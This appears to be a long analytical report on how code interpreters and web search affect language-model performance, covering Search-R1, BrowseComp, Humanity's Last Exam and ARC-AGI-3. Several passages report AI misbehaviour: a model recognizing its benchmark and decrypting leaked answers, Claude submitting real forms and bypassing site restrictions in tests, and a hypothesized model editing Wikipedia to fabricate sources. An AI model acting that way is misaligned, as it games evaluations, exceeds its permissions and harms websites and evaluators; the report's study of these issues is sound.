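The tests check only the final answer, which favors this kind of experiment. A numerical search can find that an answer is √3 without showing why, and a rating based on the intended solution doesn't account for that shortcut. So some of the 9 points may come from answers found without the insight the problem was meant to require.

Lin and Xu conclude that Python breaks the text model's "capability ceiling", but their results don't establish that there is a ceiling. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average still has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row. On the Omni-MATH problems, the gap between the two models narrowed from 17 points at four attempts to 14 at 256, and the text model was still improving. The limit of 16,384 tokens may also have cut off some of its longer solutions. Lin and Xu describe the model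 with Python in this comparison as "RL trained" and the text model only as Qwen3-8B. If the text model didn't get this extra training, some of the gain in ordinary accuracy comes from the training.

All the experiments used one size of model, so they provide no compute multiplier. A larger text model might have solved many of the 79 problems.

More tool use does not always improve accuracy. In a further experiment, Lin and Xu rewarded the model for writing code earlier. It then ran code an average of 3.3 times per AIME problem, up from 1.3, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

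### Checking sums with code

Tools can also help a model check answers. *T1* describes a system in which a small model writes many solutions to a problem. For each solution, the system writes and runs code to check the calculations, and discards the solution if the check fails. A scoring model then rates the rest.

The accompanying proof covers the simple case of a verifier that judges claims of the form a + b = c. With a and b below 1,000, there are about 2 billion such claims. The proof treats them as separate facts, so the information a nearly perfect verifier has to store in its weights grows with the cube of the range of numbers. A verifier that can run code stores none of this information. It checks every claim with the same line of code, copying in the three numbers and testing whether a + b equals c.

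A lookup table for adding numbers of up to three digits would need only a million entries, one for each pair. As with the multiplication table, a tool saves no parameters if the model has already learned the rule. Experiments with Llama models support this. As the number of three-digit calculations to check grew, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell sharply, while the 3-billion-parameter model's stayed steady. Using code largely fixed the smaller model's problem, but so did a modest increase in size.

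Code checks can still improve a small model with little extra computation. On Math-500, the 1B model with code checks scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B, although the larger model gave only one answer to each problem while the smaller one chose among up to 64. A fairer comparison keeps the 64 solutions and changes only the scoring model. A 1B scorer with code checks did better than an 8B scorer without them, and the code added only about 14% to the tokens used for checking. The checks worked best in algebra and number theory. They slightly lowered scores on geometry and on the hardest problems, where arithmetic is less often the difficulty.

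### Olympiad problems without tools

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a good test of how far a model can get in plain text. Contestants have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six problems, without calculators, and judges award up to 42 points. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for a gold medal (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

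OpenAI's result is the clearest case of success without tools. Announcing it, the researcher Alexander Wei wrote that the model had worked under the same rules as the contestants, with no tools or internet access. Google DeepMind said that its system had worked in natural language from start to finish, unlike its 2024 system, which had relied on a formal proof language. That makes heavy use of code unlikely but doesn't rule it out as clearly as Wei's statement does.

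In 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced perfect scores of 42 out of 42. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human intervention, according to the Ukrainian news report *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026). The investor Deedy Das said that four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot, also scored 42 when he gave them the problems. A ban on human help doesn't exclude a code interpreter, and neither news report mentions whether the systems had one, so the 2026 scores are weaker evidence about plain text than OpenAI's 2025 score.

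Even so, the 2025 result counts against the broad claim that language models need tools to get past a ceiling in mathematical reasoning. Any such ceiling in an 8-billion-parameter model with a 16,384-token budget was specific to that model and budget. Of Lin and Xu's results, the 9-point gain on the least algorithmic problems seems the most likely to be matched by a stronger text model. Parameters may not account for most of the 2025 result, though. OpenAI hasn't published the size of its model, and also relied on reinforcement learning and a great deal of test-time compute.

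The IMO hardly tests long calculations, because its organizers choose problems that a teenager can solve by hand. It would never include a problem that required 10 million separate checks, but such problems are common in engineering and data analysis. To solve them without an interpreter, a model has to find a shortcut or generate tokens for every step.

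## Search agents trained by reinforcement learning

A search engine is harder to use well than a calculator. A multiplication has one correct request and one correct result, but a search agent has to choose among many possible queries, judge the quality of the results and decide when it has read enough. Researchers first taught models these skills by having them imitate people, but now rely more on reinforcement learning.

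### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. At each step, the model saw the question, part of the current page and a short summary of its progress, then issued one command. It could send a query to Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page or quote a passage. After at most 100 commands, it wrote an answer based on the passages it had quoted.

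GPT-3 had not been trained on these commands, so Nakano and colleagues recorded people using the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions and trained the model to imitate them. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers also collected about 21,500 judgments of which of two answers was better, and used most of them to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people will prefer.

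Nakano and colleagues used the reward model in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the model practiced browsing and the reward model scored its answers. Judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the imitation-trained model 58% of the time. With best-of-64 sampling, the imitation-trained model answered each question 64 times and the reward model picked the best answer. Judges preferred these answers to the imitation-trained model's single answers 68% of the time. Combining the two methods added little. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning exploited flaws in the reward model, while with 64 attempts the system could visit many more websites and choose among them with hindsight.

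Best-of-64 sampling helped about as much as a 230-fold increase in parameters. On the reward model's scale, a one-point lead means that people prefer the better answer about 73% of the time. Doubling the parameters added roughly 0.09 points, although the trend was noisy. At that rate, going from the smallest model (760 million parameters) to the largest (175 billion) would add about 0.7 points, and people would prefer the larger model's answers 67% of the time. People preferred the best system's answers to those of the people it had learned from 56% of the time.

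### How Search-R1 learns to search

Demonstrations are expensive to collect. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) names this as the main weakness of methods that rely on imitation. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, used no demonstrations at all, only questions with known answers. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar method. Search-R1 works as follows:

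1. A prompt tells the model to reason first, to search whenever it lacks some knowledge, and to mark its final answer.
2. The model writes out some reasoning and then a query between two special markers. A program detects the closing marker, pauses the model and sends the query to a retriever.
3. The retriever returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The program adds them to the transcript, and the model continues from there. It can reason about what it has read, search again or answer.
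4. The attempt ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions.
5. A program compares the answer with the correct one. An exact match earns a reward and anything else earns nothing. The model gets no separate credit for sensible queries or good reasoning.
6. Training adjusts the weights to make the choices in successful attempts more likely.

The last step needs a correction because the transcript contains retrieved passages as well as the model's own words. Without the correction, training would also push the model to reproduce any Wikipedia text that appeared in its successful attempts. Jin and colleagues therefore left retrieved tokens out of the loss, much as Zhao and colleagues did with the values that their limited-memory model looked up. Averaged over seven question sets, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.1% with the correction and 34.3% without it.

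Early in training, the model's responses became shorter as it dropped filler. After about 100 steps, they grew longer again because the model had learned to search more often.

### Gains over ordinary retrieval

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on two of the seven sets of questions and tested them on all seven. The table shows average scores, using the better of two starting models for each method that involved training:

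| Method | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, no further training | 13.4% | 18.1% |
| Closed-book, reinforcement learning | 22.9% | 27.6% |
| In-context retrieval, no further training | 27.0% | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 | 32.5% | 43.1% |

The 3B model trained to search did better than the 7B model with ordinary in-context retrieval. Jin and colleagues report relative gains over in-context retrieval of 20% for the 3B model and 41% for the 7B model.

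The 41% figure comes from the best of four training runs with the 7B model. The runs differed in starting model and learning algorithm, and the other three improved on in-context retrieval by 15%, 27% and 30%. The four runs with the 3B model improved on it by 12% to 24%. Larger models did seem to gain more, as Jin and colleagues conclude, but by less than the two headline figures suggest.

Some of the gain is also unrelated to searching. Reinforcement learning raised the closed-book 7B model's score by 9.5 points, perhaps partly by training it to answer in the short form that an exact match requires. The model with in-context retrieval did not receive this training. The main comparison lacks a fairer baseline, which would be a model trained the same way but limited to one search.

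The best 7B model's lead over in-context retrieval was larger on questions that require combining facts, which is better evidence that searching repeatedly helps. On the three sets where one lookup is usually enough, it scored 52.5% on average, compared with 44.2% for in-context retrieval. On the four sets that require combining facts, it scored 36.1%, compared with 20.0%. If the question is where the director of a certain film was born, in-context retrieval searches with the question itself, which doesn't contain the director's name. A search agent can find the name first and then use it in a second search.

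### BrowseComp

Most questions in these tests take only one or two lookups. OpenAI released a much harder test, BrowseComp, in April 2025. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a question might describe a person by five loose characteristics that each fit many people. Finding the right person can take dozens of searches, but checking a proposed name takes only a few.

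People wrote BrowseComp's questions and made sure that existing systems failed on them. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that these systems included ChatGPT with and without browsing and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, a search agent that spends many steps on each question. Because OpenAI had filtered out questions that a model could answer from its weights, closed-book models of that time were bound to do badly, which makes BrowseComp a poor basis for estimating a compute multiplier.

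Search agents have improved quickly on BrowseComp. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a collection of results from November 2025, lists 51.5% for Deep Research, 54.9% for GPT-5 and 68.9% for ChatGPT Agent. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 91.5% for the new model, against 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A team of agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had already reached 93.3%, according to R&D World (2026), which cited Anthropic's documentation.

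These scores belong to complete systems, each with its own model, search engine and token budget. They can't show how much each part contributes.

### Separating the model from the retriever

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of documents so they could change the model and the retriever independently. They gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and had it find web pages that supported every clue. Student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for missing pages. The researchers also added misleading pages from Google searches on parts of each question. The final dataset has 830 questions and about 100,000 documents.

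Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly with BM25, the standard keyword formula, and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a retriever that compares vectors:

| Model | BM25 | Vector retriever | Searches per question, vector retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 |
| Search-R1, 32B | 3.9% | 10.4% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
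| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 18.4 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |

Starting from GPT-4.1 with BM25, switching to the better retriever added 21 points, while replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 added 41, about twice as much. Doing both added 56. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are low by current standards, but the comparison still separates the effect of the retriever from the effect of the model.

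The stronger models did better mostly because they were better at finding the documents. When Chen and colleagues gave the models all the supporting documents for each question, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%, up from 10.4% with the vector retriever. More than a third of Qwen3-32B's remaining errors occurred because the documents didn't fit into its context window. Qwen3-32B could therefore read and combine the evidence for most of these questions. With the vector retriever, it failed because it searched only about once per question before answering.

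Besides collecting more results, good agents write better queries. When Chen and colleagues searched once with the full text of each question, BM25's top 100 results included 4.7% of the supporting documents. GPT-5 saw about the same number of BM25 results, five from each of its 23 searches, and they included 61.7%. GPT-5 made up for much of the retriever's weakness by breaking the question into parts and using what it had already found to write new queries.

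A better retriever still made searching more efficient, letting GPT-5 find 79.0% of the supporting documents with slightly fewer searches. Access to complete documents raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6%, but Qwen3-32B's only from 10.4% to 11.7%.

The most surprising result is that the 32B version of Search-R1, after reinforcement learning, scored no higher than Qwen3-32B with the vector retriever. The two models probably had different starting points, since Jin and colleagues built Search-R1 on the older Qwen2.5. But Search-R1 also searched fewer than two times per question. Its training questions usually take one or two searches, so training may never have rewarded it for searching more. If so, the difficulty of the training questions matters as much as the training method.

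### More searches per question

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have three settings for how much effort they put into reasoning, and higher settings also make them search more. Chen and colleagues tested both sizes at each setting, and these are the results with the vector retriever:

| Model and effort | Searches per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20B, low | 1.9 | 13.4% |
| 20B, medium | 13.6 | 29.9% |
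| 20B, high | 23.9 | 34.6% |
| 120B, low | 2.2 | 24.9% |
| 120B, medium | 9.6 | 37.6% |
| 120B, high | 18.4 | 42.9% |

For both models, accuracy rose by just under 6 points each time the number of searches doubled. Each additional search therefore added less than the one before, but the gain per doubling stayed nearly constant over this range. The models also reasoned for longer at the higher settings, so the gain can't be attributed to the extra searches alone.

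The 20B model with 14 searches outscored the 120B model with two, so searching can substitute for parameters here. But the smaller model needs many more searches to match higher scores. If the trend continued, it would need about 64 searches per question to match the 120B model's score with 18.

The extension reading predicts this smooth curve, with search effort as one more quantity that developers can scale. The curve must eventually flatten because scores can't exceed 100%, and the best current agents are already on the flat part. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, tested four models with four search providers in August 2026. Its best result was 89.0%, from Claude Opus 5 with a budget of 25 turns. Anthropic's own score for the same model, with a budget of up to 10 million tokens per question, was 90.8%, which is within OpenRouter's margin of error (86.2%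 to 91.3%). The two tests used different search tools, but they suggest that effort beyond 25 turns now adds only a point or two for a model this strong.

### Parallel agents and full context windows

Developers can also run several agents on the same question at once. R&D World and Steel.dev, a public leaderboard for web agents, list scores for models with one agent and with several:

| Model | One agent | Several agents |
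|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 86.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% |

The teams did better in every case, by 2 to 5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol used a team of four agents, so a large increase in test-time compute removed about a fifth of the single agent's errors. Newer models have brought larger gains. Claude Opus 5, released two months after Opus 4.8, scored 6.5 points higher with a single agent, whereas using a team raised Opus 4.8's score by 4.2 points.

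A long search also fills the model's context window. To continue, the system must make room by either replacing earlier text with a summary (compaction) or discarding it. The choice can greatly affect the score. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, scored 69.0% with a simple method of condensing earlier text and 78.6% when the system discarded it all. That gap of almost 10 points is larger than the gain from parallel agents for any model in the table.

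Larger windows seem to reduce the problem. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has a million-token window and scored 90.4% with no such management. Compaction after 300,000 tokens raised the score only to 91.2%.

### Small agents with open weights

Search-R1 has public code and weights but is far behind current agents. Other open agents of about the same size have improved rapidly. Wizwand's November 2025 collection lists 43.4% for Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter Tongyi DeepResearch. In September 2026, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reported 84.0% for AREX-2, a 27-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from Qwen3.8, and published its weights and evaluation code.

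Steel.dev's entry for AREX-2 helps explain the score. The agent can take up to 300 turns per research round and 1,500 in total, and it relies on its own confidence rather than feedback on whether an answer is correct. Few questions may need that many turns, but the limit is far above the two dozen searches GPT-5 made per question on BrowseComp-Plus. The starting model was also newer than those available in 2025. The published scores don't show how much each of these factors, or AREX-2's own training, contributed.

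More parameters still help search agents. In the MiroThinker family of open agents, the 30-billion-parameter version scored 41.2% and the 72-billion-parameter version 47.1%. Kimi K3 scored 7 points higher than AREX-2, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 100 times as many as AREX-2, and uses almost four times as many for each token. On Li's closed-book questions about obscure facts, a hundredfold increase in parameters added about 32 points. The tests and scales differ, but the much smaller gap on BrowseComp suggests that an agent needs far fewer parameters when it can look facts up.

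A small model's weights still matter, though, because they also have to hold the skill of searching, which AREX-2 has and Qwen3-32B lacked.

### Answers in the search results

A search agent may also find the answer to a test question posted online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the public web in academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

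This kind of leak is harder to deal with than one in a datastore. Fang and colleagues could remove every document that shared a long run of text with a test question, but nobody can clean the live web this way. Developers can block pages known to contain answers, but new ones keep appearing. Leaks could also distort the scaling curves, because an agent that searches more is more likely to find a posted answer.

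The fixed collection provides a partial check on whether models relied on leaked answers, because models that did should have done worse without the live web. With the vector retriever, o3 instead scored 63.5% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 49.7% on the original test, and GPT-5 scored 70.1%, compared with 54.9%. The comparison isn't exact, because BrowseComp-Plus has far fewer documents and leaves out a third of the questions, including those whose evidence nobody could confirm. But it shows that in 2025 models could answer many of the questions through research rather than leaked answers.

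Scores above 90% are more doubtful because the answers have had longer to spread. The annotators for BrowseComp-Plus also rejected 175 of the 1,005 questions they examined, or 17%, most often because they couldn't find enough evidence for the answer. An agent that gets more than 90% right on the full test must be answering many such questions correctly. Agents may be more persistent than the annotators, who had to search for at least 20 minutes before giving up. Some of the correct answers could also come from leaked copies or the models' training data.

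### Testing on the live web

Live testing can also affect other people's websites. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use. In response, the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). BrowseComp can't run in its original form under that rule.

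Nakano and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2021. They wrote that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behavior if the model happened to try it. Their browser let the model only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, which they thought made the risk very low. They also argued that developers should meet a higher standard of proof before giving more capable models access to the web, even during training.

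A fixed collection avoids the danger to other websites and makes leaks much easier to control, but it is easier to search than the web. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding general web pages to their collection, which grew from about 100,000 documents to 9.8 million. With the vector retriever, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% and Search-R1's from 10.4% to 8.3%. Both agents rarely searched more than twice, so the score of an agent that keeps rewriting its queries might fall less.

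## Frontier and small models with and without tools

Developers of the largest models often test them on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) both with and without tools. HLE has 2,500 questions written by specialists in mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the answers as unambiguous and easy to check, but hard to find with a quick internet search. The weights are the same in both tests, so the difference between the scores is a rough measure of what tools add to a frontier model.

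### Paired scores on Humanity's Last Exam

R&D World collected these pairs from the developers' own documents. The last two columns follow from the scores:

| Model | Closed-book | With tools | Points gained | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
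| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |

Tools added fewer points for the models that scored higher without them. They removed about the same share of errors for the first three models and a smaller share for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scored 2.2 points higher than Mythos Preview without tools but 0.2 points lower with them. On 2,500 questions, chance can move a score near 60% up or down by about 2 points, so this is weak evidence that tools have started to matter less. All four pairs of scores also date from the first half of 2026, too short a period to show a trend across generations.

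Mythos 5 without tools scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 with them. On this test, a better closed-book model could make up for the missing tools, as the extension reading predicts. Anthropic hasn't published the size or training compute of either model, so outsiders can't convert the comparison into a compute multiplier.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, 9.7 points higher than Mythos 5 with tools five months earlier. This gain is nearly twice what tools added to Mythos 5's score. Since both models had tools, the gain must come mostly from the newer model or from changes in the test setup. Without a matching closed-book score for Fable 5.2, it is unclear whether tools now help more or less than they did in June.

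HLE probably understates the value of search, because it was designed to exclude questions that a quick search could answer. BrowseComp has the opposite bias, since OpenAI filtered out questions that models could answer from their weights. Tools can help much more with other work. On GDP.pdf, a set of 100 prompts about real PDF documents, Python tools raised the score from 72.7% to 87.6%, removing more than half of the errors (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

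### Other differences between the two tests

Turning tools on can also give a model more test-time compute. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview with tools could search the web, open pages, run code and use up to 3 million tokens per question, with the system condensing earlier text every 50,000 tokens. Some of its 7.9-point gain may therefore come from the extra compute. Anthropic tried to keep leaked answers out of the result by blocking pages known to discuss HLE. It also had another model check the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had taken it from such a page.

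Refusals can change scores by as much as tools do. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with stricter safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE questions and scored 53%. Artificial Analysis lists 55.5% for Fable 5 at maximum effort, with Opus 4.8 answering the questions that Fable 5 refused. Anthropic's closed-book score for Mythos 5 was 59.0%, so the choice of version and tester changed the score by 3.5 to 6 points, while tools changed it by 5.5 points.

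Effort settings also complicate comparisons, mainly those between developers. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic ran Mythos 5 at maximum effort and averaged five trials. But *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) describes a coding comparison in which Fable 5.2 ran at its second-highest setting and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. The highest setting isn't always the best, since Fable 5.2 scored lower on the same test at maximum effort than at the cheaper setting below it.

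Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that other rankings often mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only subset.

### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

Two scores for the same model may differ for reasons unrelated to tools. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by exploring. That score came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC Prize's standard setup.

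ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference, using the model's predecessor. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it grows too long. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one.

The 37-point gap comes from letting the model build on its earlier reasoning, not from tools, since neither setup gave it a search engine or a code interpreter. On games that GPT-6 Astra solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens in total when the system kept its reasoning. Its score in the standard setup dropped sharply at lower effort settings, to 17.5% at low effort, but never fell below 96.7% in the adapted setup.

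ARC Prize let the model run code in a third setup, called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and predicting the guards' movements. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

OpenAI had raised the issue of lost reasoning about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 setup. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes this partly to a system that discarded the model's reasoning and cut off older text. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and runs them the same way in its products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores exclude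 provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now reports results from both setups.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the setup too much credit for the 99.9% score. Similar settings only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, so much of the improvement since then must have come from the newer model. But the setup can change which model scores higher. On ARC Prize's list, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2. In the standard setup, Fable 5.2 scored 79%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026).

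Training probably affects the paired HLE scores in a similar way. Developers now train models to work with search and code, so models have had less practice working without them. A model trained to work entirely in text might score higher without tools. If so, the table of HLE scores overstates how much tools add.

### Karpathy's cognitive core

A model that can look up facts may not need to be large. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has proposed a small "cognitive core" that reasons well and finds most facts elsewhere. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes him describing a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability." Global Advisors, a consultancy, reports that he thinks one billion parameters or even fewer might be enough. He argues that people remember facts poorly and that this forces them to learn general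 patterns. A model with little memory would face the same pressure.

In a 2024 post that Simon Willison quoted, Karpathy explained why models have to get larger before they can get smaller. Ordinary pretraining trains a model to predict arbitrary web text, where examples of good thinking are mixed with facts. Developers need large models to rewrite that text into better training material for smaller models.

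The part of the proposal about facts has good support. Llama 3.1 8B with Wikipedia search did far better on SimpleQA than closed-book Llama 3.1 405B. Closed-book factual accuracy still rises with model size. But among models of the same size, Li found almost no improvement in it since 2023, even though their general abilities had improved a great deal. This is what one would expect if developers can fit better reasoning, but not more facts, into the same number of parameters.

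It is less certain that a model can reason well without stored facts. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that a model may need stored examples of a technique to use it. He also cites Anthropic research that found larger models have better abstractions. Given a question about dogs, a small model activates only a pattern for "dog", while a large one also activates patterns for broader concepts like "animal" or "pet". If good reasoning depends on such abstractions, a strong core might have to be large.

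One way to test this is with problems that require almost no factual knowledge, such as the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize lists scores of 42.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and 60.4% for Kimi K3, which has about 100 times as many parameters. On BrowseComp, where the agent can look things up, Kimi K3 led AREX-2, a 27-billion-parameter agent built from Qwen3.8, by only 7 points. The small model was further behind on the test with nothing to look up, which fits Goedecke's objection. However, AREX-2 had extra training for research tasks, and one pair of models can't settle the question.

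Small models are also improving quickly on these puzzles. Inkling Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 40.1% in July 2026, and Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% in November, though the new version may be larger despite its name. Inkling 2 Small scored only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, in a setup that ARC Prize's list doesn't specify. Solving a puzzle from given examples seems to be much easier for such a model than exploring a new game, and a cognitive core would have to explore to find information it doesn't store.

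Larger models can use search too, and often use it better, as the larger of the two gpt-oss models did on BrowseComp-Plus. A small model with search can easily beat a large closed-book model on obscure facts, but that doesn't make it as good as a large model with search.

### Where small models go wrong with tools

A cognitive core would have to detect when it needs help, write good queries, and answer correctly from what it finds. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-32B often failed to detect when it needed help, while GPT-5 wrote good queries. Llama 3.1 8B, without instruction tuning, missed about a third of a set of SimpleQA questions even with the right Wikipedia page in its prompt.

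Tools can even make a small model worse. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, gave seven models questions from MMLU, GPQA and three sets of mathematics problems. They told each model to answer once using only its internal memory and once using only external tools, then compared the two answers. The accuracy columns below come from adding up their results for questions that the model got right both ways or only one way:

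| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with tools | Answers that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 81.4% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.0% | 78.9% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 81.3% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 73.9% | 70.6% | 26.9% |
| QwQ 32B | 54.5% | 26.7% | 75.4% |
| Watt 8B | 53.2% | 39.1% | 48.6% |
| Groq Llama 3 8B | 48.8% | 11.9% | 83.2% |

Tools raised the scores of three of the four largest models and lowered those of the three smallest. Groq's 8B model was right from memory but wrong with tools on 38.1% of the questions, while the reverse was true of only 1.2%. Always trusting the tool would therefore have made this model much less accurate than answering from memory.

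Disagreements were most common in arithmetic, where a working calculator gives the exact answer, so the most likely cause is that the models called the tools badly, as in Jacovi and colleagues' earlier experiments. Cheng and colleagues tried to help the models resolve the conflicts with warnings about misinformation and with extra retrieved text, but neither worked well.

The experiment understates how well tools work in normal use, because the models had to use them even on questions that didn't call for one. The models are also old, and QwQ's low score when answering from memory suggests that the prompts suited some of them badly. Cheng and colleagues conclude that conflicts become much rarer at about 70 billion parameters. But the two 8B models, which came from different developers, had very different rates of disagreement, so training probably matters as well as size.

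## What the bitter lesson says about retrieval and tools

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation work best in the long run, by a large margin. His explanation was that computation keeps getting cheaper. The amount available hardly changes during one research project, so building in human knowledge looks like the best way to make progress. Over decades, the available computation grows enormously, and methods that can use it perform better.

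Sutton's first example was chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. Computer Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton thought that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but that progress then levels off until somebody succeeds by scaling up search and learning instead.

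The essay doesn't mention retrieval or tools, so applying it to them takes some interpretation.

### Two meanings of "search"

Sutton used "search" to mean working through possibilities. A chess program considers a move, then each possible reply, then each answer to that reply, and scores the positions it reaches. With more computation it looks further ahead and usually finds a better move. A search engine instead finds stored text that matches a query. That takes computation too, but once a program has found the five passages closest to "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?", more computation won't improve them.

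A search agent can still search in Sutton's sense when it considers several possibilities, uses what it reads to rule some of them out, and gets better results with more computation. BrowseComp questions require this kind of search. To identify a person from five loose clues, for example, an agent has to propose candidates, check each one and drop those that don't fit. On BrowseComp-Plus, OpenAI's gpt-oss models did better when they searched more, although they also reasoned for longer. Looking up Roosevelt's date of birth is not search in this sense, because one query is enough to find it.

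Sutton's kind of search does not need documents either. The Python program that Qwen3-8B wrote to test 10,000 pairs of polygons is one example, and sampling 64 answers and picking the best is another.

Unlike a chess program, which can find a move that nobody has ever played, an agent answering a BrowseComp question can only find what somebody has already written, though it may be the first to combine the information.

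### The case that offloading fits the lesson

The gains from offloading grow with data and computation, which is the property Sutton cared about most. Scores on factual questions rose as the MassiveDS datastore grew, and indexing text takes far less compute than training on it.

Models can also learn to use tools, so developers don't have to script each step. Search-R1 learned to search by being rewarded for correct final answers. *GrepSeek* (2026) describes training small agents to explore raw text with ordinary shell commands, the typed instructions programmers use to handle files. In *CodeGrep* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model learns by reinforcement learning to find the files relevant to a reported bug. It then passes the list to a separate coding agent whose weights stay fixed.

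Sutton's closing wish for agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered" offers another argument for retrieval. A small model that finds the information it needs seems closer to what he wanted than a closed-book model with most of Wikipedia in its weights.

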